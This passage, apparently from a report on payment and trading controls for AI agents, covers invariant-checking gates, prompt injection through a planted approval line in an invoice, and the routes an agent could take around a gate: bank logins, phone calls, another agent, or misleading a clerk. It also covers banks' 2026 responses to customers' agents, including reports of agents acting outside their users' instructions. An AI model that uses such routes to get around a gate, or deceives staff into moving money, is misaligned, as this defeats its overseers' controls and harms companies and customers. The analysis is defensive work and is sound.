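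Bank payments raise a problem that the prototype doesn't solve. If the connection to the bank fails after the agent sends the $30,000, the gate may be unable to determine whether the money left. Releasing the reservation could allow an overspend, and sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice. Peng and Wu suggest keeping the money reserved and giving the payment a fixed identifier so that the company can reconcile its records with the bank's, but they leave designing and testing this to future work.

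### What the proof about invariants covers

The budget limit is an invariant, a statement that must remain true after every change. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that a design called Agentic Redux preserves such invariants. In this design, agents can't change the shared records themselves. They send proposals to a central program, which handles one at a time. It calculates what the records would look like after the proposed action and then applies this rule:

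next records = proposed records, if they satisfy every invariant; otherwise, current records

If the records satisfy the invariants at the start, they still satisfy them after every proposal, in whatever order the proposals arrive, because the program either keeps the old records or replaces them with new ones it has checked. In the example, the program accepts the first $30,000 payment because the total becomes $90,000, and rejects the second because the total would become $120,000.

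In Sterling's example, two agents propose spending $45,000 and $60,000 from a $100,000 budget. Each proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it, a failure database researchers call "write skew". The proof rules this out even if the agents hallucinate or follow planted instructions, because the central program checks the result of each proposal regardless of where it came from.

The guarantee applies to the records, which may not match the company's actual spending. Suppose the records show $60,000 but omit $20,000 spent on a company card, so the true figure is $80,000. The program approves a $30,000 payment and records a total of $90,000. The invariant holds in the records, but actual spending has reached $110,000. Sterling explicitly excludes badly specified invariants and the accurate recording of outside information from its scope.

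Sterling also describes a version in which a human supervisor decides difficult cases. The supervisor can approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the guarantee holds here only if every change the supervisor makes is safe. The proof also assumes that all other activity stops while the supervisor decides, a condition that is hard to meet in an accounts department with several approvals pending.

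A human expert writes the ontology mentioned in the paper's title, and a language model uses it to work out the agents' roles and the invariants. The proof takes those invariants as given and would apply equally to a list written by hand, so the ontology is less central than the title suggests. The worked examples concern billing for drug tests and disclosing software vulnerabilities, not payments.

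Sterling says that a language model wrote about 90% of the formal proof appendix, and reports catching errors in earlier versions. This matters less for the budget result, because its main argument is short enough to check by hand. The longer technical proofs deserve an independent review before anyone relies on them.

### When a model supplies the facts

Companies may want a language model to supply some of the gate's facts, because many appear only in documents. Suppose a rule requires each payment to equal the invoice total. The model misreads £4,200 as £42,000, proposes a £42,000 payment, and enters the same figure in the gate as the invoice total. The two figures match, so the gate allows the payment. Comparing the payment with the purchase order would probably have exposed the mistake, because the purchase order amount doesn't depend on the model's reading of the invoice.

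Zheng and colleagues measured a simple case of this problem. A version guard relies on the version number of the record the agent read. On the replayed proposals, the guard allowed no unsafe changes when the surrounding software stored that number, but 4.9% of decisions were unsafe when the model wrote it into its proposal.

Suppose an agent reads version 17 of a record, and a harmful change then creates version 18. If the model mistakenly writes "18" in its proposal, the guard allows the action because the number matches the current version. Phi-4-mini wrote a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number much more reliably, and at most 1.1% of their decisions were unsafe. Larger models would probably do well too, but the software already has the number, so the model doesn't need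 to supply it.

The models' confidence scores wouldn't have helped identify the unsafe proposals. The models scored 87% of their proposals in the highest confidence band, and the scores predicted safety about as well as chance. This is unsurprising, since the models had no information about the changes that made their proposals unsafe.

When a model reads facts from documents, prompt injection can affect the gate again. A fixed rule ignores a line planted in an invoice to make it look as if a manager has approved the payment. But if a model reads the invoice and fills in a field called "approved", the line may cause it to enter "yes", and the fixed rule will then accept that answer. A second model reading the same invoice could catch some ordinary misreadings, but the planted line might cause the same error in both.

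A company can reduce this risk by letting a model's answers stop a payment but never authorise one. For example, the gate could hold an invoice that a model flags as a duplicate, but it would take approvals, verified account numbers and budget totals only from systems that the agent can't edit. A mistaken answer could then delay a legitimate payment but not release a bad one. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, those systems may have no account number for it, so a person would have to confirm the number with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

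## Can an agent move money without passing the gate?

A gate can't stop a payment that never reaches it, even if its rules are correct and its facts are accurate. Complete mediation, which means that every action has to pass the check, is hard to achieve with a bank account because a bank takes instructions through its website, app and call centre, card networks, and other companies' software. A company's gate checks only the instructions sent through it.

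### Five routes to one payment

Suppose a company's gate blocks a £4,200 payment to the attacker's account on the fraudulent Hallam Paper invoice. This stops the agent from sending the money through the payment tool, but the money could still reach the account by four other routes.

If the agent can log in to the bank's website with the company's password, it can fill in the transfer form as a clerk would. The company can prevent this by never giving the agent the password. Otherwise the limit has to come from the bank, which could hold any first payment to a new payee.

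An agent with a voice service might phone the bank. That call bypasses the company's software, so any limit depends on the bank's staff and the checks the bank's system makes before releasing money. Those checks should include the same payee rules and daily totals that apply online.

An agent without a payment tool might also pass the request to a second agent that has one. A gate on the second agent would check the payment, but it might lack the history that made the request suspicious. FORGE can follow a chain of events across several agents, but only if all of them report their events to it, which another company's agent probably wouldn't do.

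Finally, the agent may get a person to move the money. It tells a clerk that Hallam Paper has changed banks, and the clerk pays the new account. A gate on the agent's tools would not stop this payment, and the bank's records would show a genuine employee making an ordinary transfer. The bank could still hold the payment because the account is new, and the company could require a second employee to confirm any change of account.

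All five routes end at the bank that holds the money. That makes the bank the natural place for a limit that must cover every route, such as a daily total, even though it has no copy of the invoice.

### What US banks and brokers did in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Meta unveiled Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its user. Bank customers could give such an agent their login and ask it to manage their cash, and this password route soon became the subject of a public dispute in the United States. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how four institutions responded between 13 and 20 October. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (IBTimes UK) adds Bank of America to the list.

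| Institution | What it did about outside agents | What it allowed or planned instead |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked agents from logging in as retail customers | Read-only data through open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked unauthorised agents at login | Connections that Schwab controls |
| Citigroup | Barred agents from logging in or transacting on its platforms | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
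| Bank of America | Limited agents' access to consumer deposits | A person authorises any money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | Wrote new terms, with no outright block | Agent use at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, according to *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Nair, Basil and colleagues, Reuters, 22 October). Yet in June the firm had announced that it was opening its stock-plan systems to agents built by corporate clients, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. Those agents use an approved connection. Morgan Stanley, like most of these firms, seems to have objected to how agents gained access.

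The most serious allegation came from Axios, also on 22 October. According to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*, unnamed people told Axios that banks had detected agents in customers' accounts, that some agents had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centres. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that in many of these cases, customers had given the agents their logins. Axios did not say how many accounts were affected and identified no confirmed losses.

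Two sources told Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents acted independently came from Axios. Morgan Stanley said it had observed no rogue agents on its platforms. The reports are good evidence that some customers share passwords with agents and that banks try to stop it, but not that there have been widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

It is also hard to tell what "independently" meant in these cases, because a bank records each transfer but not what the customer asked the agent to do. An unexpected transfer could be the agent's mistake or something the customer requested.

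In mid-October, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking major agents ten to twenty times a week (Digital Trends, *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*). On 28 October he told a conference that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). The two figures may count different things, so they don't show that attempts were growing. Both are tiny compared with the 10.7 million trades Schwab's clients make on an average day.

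Wurster took the low numbers as a sign that few clients want agents involved in their finances. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the agents it recognises. According to National Law Review, an agent using a customer's password has the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record, so nobody outside can tell how many agent logins the count misses. Meta has said it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when an agent is acting for a customer, which would help with agents that identify themselves.

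Banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, reports a warning from Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could keep moving households' cash to wherever it earns the most. Checking accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts paid 3.3% to 5%. Moving $10,000 from 0.1% to 3.3% would earn the customer an extra $320 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap deposit. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online.

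The security concerns don't depend on that motive. But a block also stops transfers that would benefit the customer, and a bank has little incentive to count those.

### A connection that the broker controls

Schwab's alternative to a shared password is a connection it runs itself, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Once the client authorises the connection, the agent can use the operations Schwab permits. Under the plan Wurster described in October, an agent could look up a balance or retrieve research but not move money.

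If planted text led the agent to request a transfer, Schwab's server would refuse. As IBTimes UK notes, this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets, since MCP does not by itself make a connection read-only. The arrangement also fits Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check, because the permissions are on Schwab's systems, where an agent running on the client's computer should be unable to edit them.

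By November, the connection was no longer read-only for some clients. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* (2026) describes a pilot for selected clients who use Anthropic's Claude. Those whose accounts are enabled for thinkorswim, Schwab's trading platform, can also prepare, place and manage trades through Claude. The client has to be "in-the-loop", but the announcement doesn't specify whether that means approving each order. It doesn't mention transfers out of the account, which Wurster had ruled out on the October earnings call. According to Cohen, a separate Claude connection for financial advisers can only read data.

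A ban on transfers protects the client from theft but not from bad trades. If an agent puts $50,000 into a stock that then falls by 20%, the client loses $10,000 even though no money has left Schwab. Preventing that would require a limit on trades, such as a maximum order size.

Robinhood, another broker, gives agents more freedom. It announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that these agent accounts have separate funds, preset limits and a kill switch, and that the customer bears the risk. Separate funds cap the loss without anyone having to recognise a bad trade. If the account holds $1,000 and the agent can't borrow, it can lose at most $1,000.

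Read-only access to bank accounts mostly runs through open banking providers such as Plaid, which retrieve account data with the customer's permission. In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to offer this access to third parties that customers authorise. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a proposed revision to the White House for review. National Law Review expects the revised rule to influence how agents connect, but for now each bank largely sets its own terms.

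### Terms that put the loss on the customer

Wells Fargo's new terms, effective 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told customers who share access that they should understand the "liability transfer".

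Such terms may make customers more careful, but they don't stop a payment. If an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account, the terms help determine who bears the loss.

It is unclear who bears the loss when an agent moves money using a customer's login. A person in the banking industry told Reuters that a transaction can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login, but IBTimes UK says responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contract. According to National Law Review, regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Until it is clarified, customers who connect an agent should probably assume that they will bear the loss, which makes the limits they set more important.

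### Where a limit can be enforced

A limit can be in the agent's software, at the bank or broker, in the payment method, or in the wallet that holds the money. Each place has a different owner and different information.

| Place | Who controls it | What it can limit | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in the agent's software | Whoever runs the agent | Each tool call, using the invoice and the user's request | Payments made by other routes |
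| Bank or broker | The institution | Every transfer or trade from the account | The invoice and the user's request |
| Payment mandate | The customer sets it and the payment provider enforces it | Payee, amount and expiry date | Payments made outside the mandate |
| Card limit | The card issuer, often with settings the customer chooses | Spending on that card | Bank transfers, other cards and, often, what the customer bought |
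| Blockchain wallet with spending rules | Whoever can change the rules | Transfers out of that wallet | Invoices, identities and funds held elsewhere |

The gate in the agent's software has the most context, so it is the best place to compare a payment with an invoice or the user's request, but it is also the closest to the agent. Developers reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised bounds during tests, and Pan says such incidents heightened concerns about giving AI systems more autonomy. A limit at the bank would still apply if the agent's software failed.

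A payment mandate records what the customer has authorised, for example "pay Hallam Paper up to £4,500 by 31 October". The payment provider compares each request with the mandate and rejects any that doesn't match. This would stop a payment of £42,000 caused by a misread invoice. It would stop the fraudulent payment only if the mandate included Hallam Paper's account number. The customer also has to create the mandate through a channel the agent can't use, because otherwise the agent could set its own limits.

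A card limit is a cruder control. If a company gives its agent a card with a £500 monthly limit, the issuer declines any payment that would take the month's total above £500, but it may well approve £400 to a dishonest shop.

Blockchain wallets differ because they may not involve a bank. With an ordinary wallet, anyone who has the private key can sign a transfer, the network carries out any valid signed transfer, and usually nobody can reverse it. Some wallets instead keep the money in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases funds only when its conditions hold. The contract might require the recipient to be on an approved list and the day's total to stay below £1,000.

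Such a contract checks every transfer out of the wallet, whichever software requested it. If the agent can't change the contract, this comes close to complete mediation for those funds. But the contract can't determine who owns an approved address or whether an invoice is genuine unless someone supplies that information. The Freysa game had a simpler protection, because its agent couldn't lose more than the pot.

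A limit in one place can stop payments that limits elsewhere miss. Suppose two departments run separate agents that pay from the same bank account, and each agent has its own gate with a daily limit of £50,000. Each agent proposes a £45,000 payment on the same day. Each gate allows its own agent's payment because it has no record of the other, and £90,000 leaves the account. A daily limit of £60,000 at the bank would allow the first payment and stop the second.

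The bank can apply that limit without knowing that either agent exists. The company would need an exemption or a separate account for its payroll. If the company keeps money at a second bank, it needs a limit there too. The bank's limit would not stop a £4,200 payment to the attacker's account, which only a check on the payee could catch.

A company can also reduce the number of routes around the gate by listing every password, card, key and person able to release its money, then withdrawing the agent's access to all but the gated tool. This may do more for complete mediation than a better rule language would.

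### A flag does not stop a payment

Banks and companies often have monitoring that covers more routes than their gates do. A monitor may record a website transfer that the gate never checked, but staff may only find it in the next morning's report, too late to prevent the payment.

In one experiment, acting on a monitor's flags cut the attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8%. If the monitor had only recorded its flags, the rate would have stayed at 48.3%. The temporal rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested also blocked nothing, so their detection rates don't measure prevention.

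A slow monitor can work as a gate if the bank delays payments long enough for staff to cancel them. Suppose a bank's fraud software flags a transfer to a new account two minutes after the agent requests it. Staff can still cancel it if the bank holds first payments to new accounts for an hour. If the bank sends the money within seconds, they have to ask the receiving bank to return it, and the fraudster may already have moved it on. However, holding first payments also delays the honest ones to new suppliers.

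US bank supervisors now ask about both prevention and recovery when banks use their own agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework covers limits on what an AI system may do, human approval for consequential decisions, records that let staff reconstruct what the system did, and procedures for suspending it or reversing its actions. The framework creates no new requirements, and it concerns banks' own systems, not customers' agents.

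PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the framework puts autonomous payment bots in the highest of four risk levels. Under the framework, a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't provide real oversight. Reviewers need the skills, the facts and the power to refuse.

That warning applies equally to customers who approve their agents' actions. If Bank of America asks a clerk to confirm "£4,200 to Hallam Paper", the clerk will probably agree, because the company does owe Hallam Paper £4,200. The clerk is more likely to stop the fraud if the screen shows the account number and a note that the company has never paid that account.

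## How have hard limits worked in automated trading?

Brokers have had to run automatic checks on orders for more than a decade, so the stock market has a longer record of such checks, with real money at stake, than any benchmark for AI agents. The programs being checked are mostly trading algorithms, which decide the timing, price and size of orders. When a check fails badly, regulators sometimes investigate and publish a detailed account of what went wrong.

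### What a broker must check before an order goes out

In the United States, the main requirement is Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it partly because some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without checking their orders, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which gives the reasons for the rule, works through an example. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

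1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

The rule itself, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject three main kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders whose price or size is out of range, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
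- orders that break a legal requirement that applies before entry, or that come from someone barred from trading the security.

The rule contains no figures, so each broker sets its own limits. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", although it may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is a registered broker. This is close to Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor, since customers can't loosen the checks on their own orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Rashie says the Lean-Agent Protocol would satisfy this rule.

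The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the technical standard for algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, is more specific. It lists the controls a firm must have, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. The last column below is an inference about payments, which the standard doesn't cover.

| Control | Effect on orders | Nearest equivalent for a payment agent |
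|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Comparing the amount with a purchase order |
| Maximum value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders | A limit on each payment |
| Message limit | Stops a firm from sending too many orders, changes or cancellations | A limit on payment requests per hour |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated person re-enables it | Suspending the agent after a set number of payments |
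| Kill function | Cancels any or all orders that haven't yet traded | Cancelling payments that the bank hasn't yet sent |

A firm must count an order against its limits as soon as it sends the order, before any trade takes place. This serves the same purpose as reserving money for an approved payment.

RTS 6 also lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. The FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* adds a second set of controls by requiring trading venues to run their own price collars and size limits.

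### Knight Capital, August 2012

The market access rule predates the losses at Knight Capital, a large US broker, although some accounts describe it as a response to them. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, adopted it that November, and required brokers to comply from July 2011, with some parts postponed until the end of November 2011. Knight's accident happened on 1 August 2012, when the firm already had a legal duty to have controls against it.

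The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the accident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its router, SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

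In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, which left the old code running there. On 1 August, the other seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

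The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had several controls that might have stopped this, but most checked orders before they reached its order router, SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so those checks correctly passed them, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A payment gate would have the same weakness if it checked the user's instruction to pay an invoice but not each transfer the agent then made.

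Knight also limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best quoted price. The limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. It probably wouldn't have helped much anyway, because a price limit doesn't stop a program from buying far too many shares at a reasonable price.

Knight's most relevant limit was a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but Knight hadn't linked it to any software that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted almost at once. Knight had the means to build such a block, since some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically at a loss limit. But the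 account also held other kinds of positions, so a block would have interrupted some legitimate business too.

People had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Senior staff watched the account's positions grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when volumes were high. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made them run Power Peg too.

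Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. In the review, Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A company could easily make the same mistake with an agent by testing that every rule in its gate fires correctly without asking which actions never reach the gate.

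In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over its 2012 losses. SEC (2013) described the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

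### Citigroup in London, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains its fine. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

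The trader did check the total, but an outside price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. This looked like the expected figure for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

Citigroup's order-entry system had "hard" blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and "soft" blocks, which a trader could. The basket triggered 711 warnings in one pop-up window. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) classifies 65 of them as hard and the rest as soft. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

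| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

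The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value, and less than 1% of it was sold. But the $1.4 billion sold was about 24 times the amount the trader had intended to sell. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them.

The algorithm was meant to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day, which also limited the damage. It had started on nearly every order it received, but most of their value was still unsold after 14 minutes. The loss would probably have been much larger if the software had sent all the orders to the market at once. A limit on how fast an agent can send money out gives people time to notice errors that no rule covers.

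The hard blocks let so much through because of how high Citigroup had set them. One blocked any single stock order above $2 billion. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. In the mistaken basket it was about $1.3 billion, which was still under the limit, so most orders passed. The London desk had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

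Citigroup had another hard block that compared the size of an order with the stock's normal daily trading volume. It covered orders sent directly to an exchange but not those sent through the algorithm, as this basket was. The FCA found that this block would also have cancelled the whole basket if it had applied.

The soft blocks included a $100 million limit on the whole basket. This limit was triggered, but because price data was missing, its warning stated only that the software couldn't find the basket's value. A fail-safe default would have stopped the order at that point, since nobody should send a basket to market when the software can't calculate its value.

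A further control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders. The staff who normally watched for such problems were on leave, and the team covering for them didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders.

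The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, without following an order through all of them. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup introduced the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit on each stock order to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The new basket limit would stop a repeat of this error, but it wouldn't stop a trader who intended $58 million from entering $3 billion. The lower limit on each stock order might not catch that either, because the average order would be under $9 million. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

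### What carries over to AI agents

These two cases are evidence of how hard limits fail, but they can't give a failure rate. Regulators publish findings when controls fail and the damage is visible, and firms rarely report how many mistakes their controls stopped. Nothing in the findings suggests that a hard block at Citigroup let through an order it should have stopped. The firms lost money because limits were missing, too high, not connected to anything, or attached to the wrong route. An AI agent's gate can have any of these faults.

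The soft blocks have a worse record, which matters for plans to have a person approve an agent's actions. The trader who made the mistake also dismissed the warnings about it. Soft blocks would be even weaker against an agent that operates the trading screen itself, because it could click "Override soft warnings" as easily as it fills in the order. For agents, an override should probably work as RTS 6 requires for blocked orders, with someone else verifying and authorising each one through a channel the agent can't use.

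AI agents differ from these earlier cases mainly in how they might respond when an order is refused. Power Peg repeated one faulty step and never looked for another way to trade. At Citigroup, the hard blocks cancelled 58 orders and nobody tried to send them again. The limit applied only to single orders, so an agent told to sell the same basket might have split each cancelled order into pieces below $2 billion, all of which would have passed.

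An earlier accident at Citigroup, which the PRA also describes, is a closer comparison. In May 2018, a client was moving its shares to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup needed to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders, but only the first, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They also didn't notice until afterwards that the exchange had rejected the matching sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

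The exchange's limit worked as designed, and the staff were allowed to split the order. The loss came from the new plan they made under time pressure after the refusal. An agent may make such plans many times a day. A cap on the total across all related orders would limit the damage, and so would a version of the execution throttle that suspends an agent after several refusals until a person has reviewed what it was trying to do.

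Trading is also an easier setting for a gate than most of an agent's work. An order has a few standard fields and can reach the exchange only through a connection that the exchange recognises. The gate can also check the order against the market price, which is set independently of the agent. A payment to a new supplier has no market price to check against, and the agent may be able to bypass the gate by using a browser or a phone line. Citigroup could cancel orders that hadn't traded, but a company often can't recall a payment once the bank has sent it.

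Neither accident involved anyone trying to get past the limits. The FCA notes that a hard limit on the whole basket would also reduce the risk of deliberate abuse, which is plausible because a limit on value applies regardless of intent. But an attacker who knew the limit could stay below it, and the cases provide no evidence about how often that would work.

### Where supervisors stood in 2026

Supervisors have begun to address AI agents directly, but mostly through guidance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. It was FINRA's first annual oversight report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Two of the risks, according to Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, are that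 agents may act beyond what the user intended and may disclose sensitive information. FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision designed for agents.

The report creates no new rules, but GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* predicts that FINRA's examiners will look at how firms manage AI in practice. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) notes that firms must also keep their written supervisory procedures in line with the technology they use. A broker that gave an agent a trading tool without updating its procedures would therefore have to explain why it had not updated them.

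On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance, called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

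The guidance also narrows the definition of a model to exclude deterministic processes based on rules, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A gate with fixed rules seems to fit that description. If so, the guidance covers neither a bank's payment agent nor the gate that checks it, though it presumably still covers a conventional statistical model that scores payments for fraud.

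Regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply to the excluded systems, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. A bank would face criticism only if poor risk management led to unsafe practices or broke the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. The OCC's November framework for examiners fills part of the gap by addressing limits on what an AI system may do.

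In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. FSB (2026) encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them in decisions about strategy, technology and risk. The practices cover governance, the stages of developing and using an AI system, cyber risk and outside suppliers. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the consultation defines agentic AI as systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, and that the FSB expected to publish a final version in October.

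None of these documents legally requires a gate on an agent. For share trading in the US, the most concrete requirement is still the 2010 rule, which makes no exception for orders that a language model proposes. A broker that lets customers' agents trade must apply its own credit, price and size checks, regardless of any checks the agent's developer has added.

Those checks mainly protect the broker and the market, because the rule's financial controls are meant to limit the broker's exposure. An order that is correctly priced and within the customer's means would pass them, however risky the stock. Limits that protect the customer therefore have to be set by the customer or offered voluntarily by the broker.
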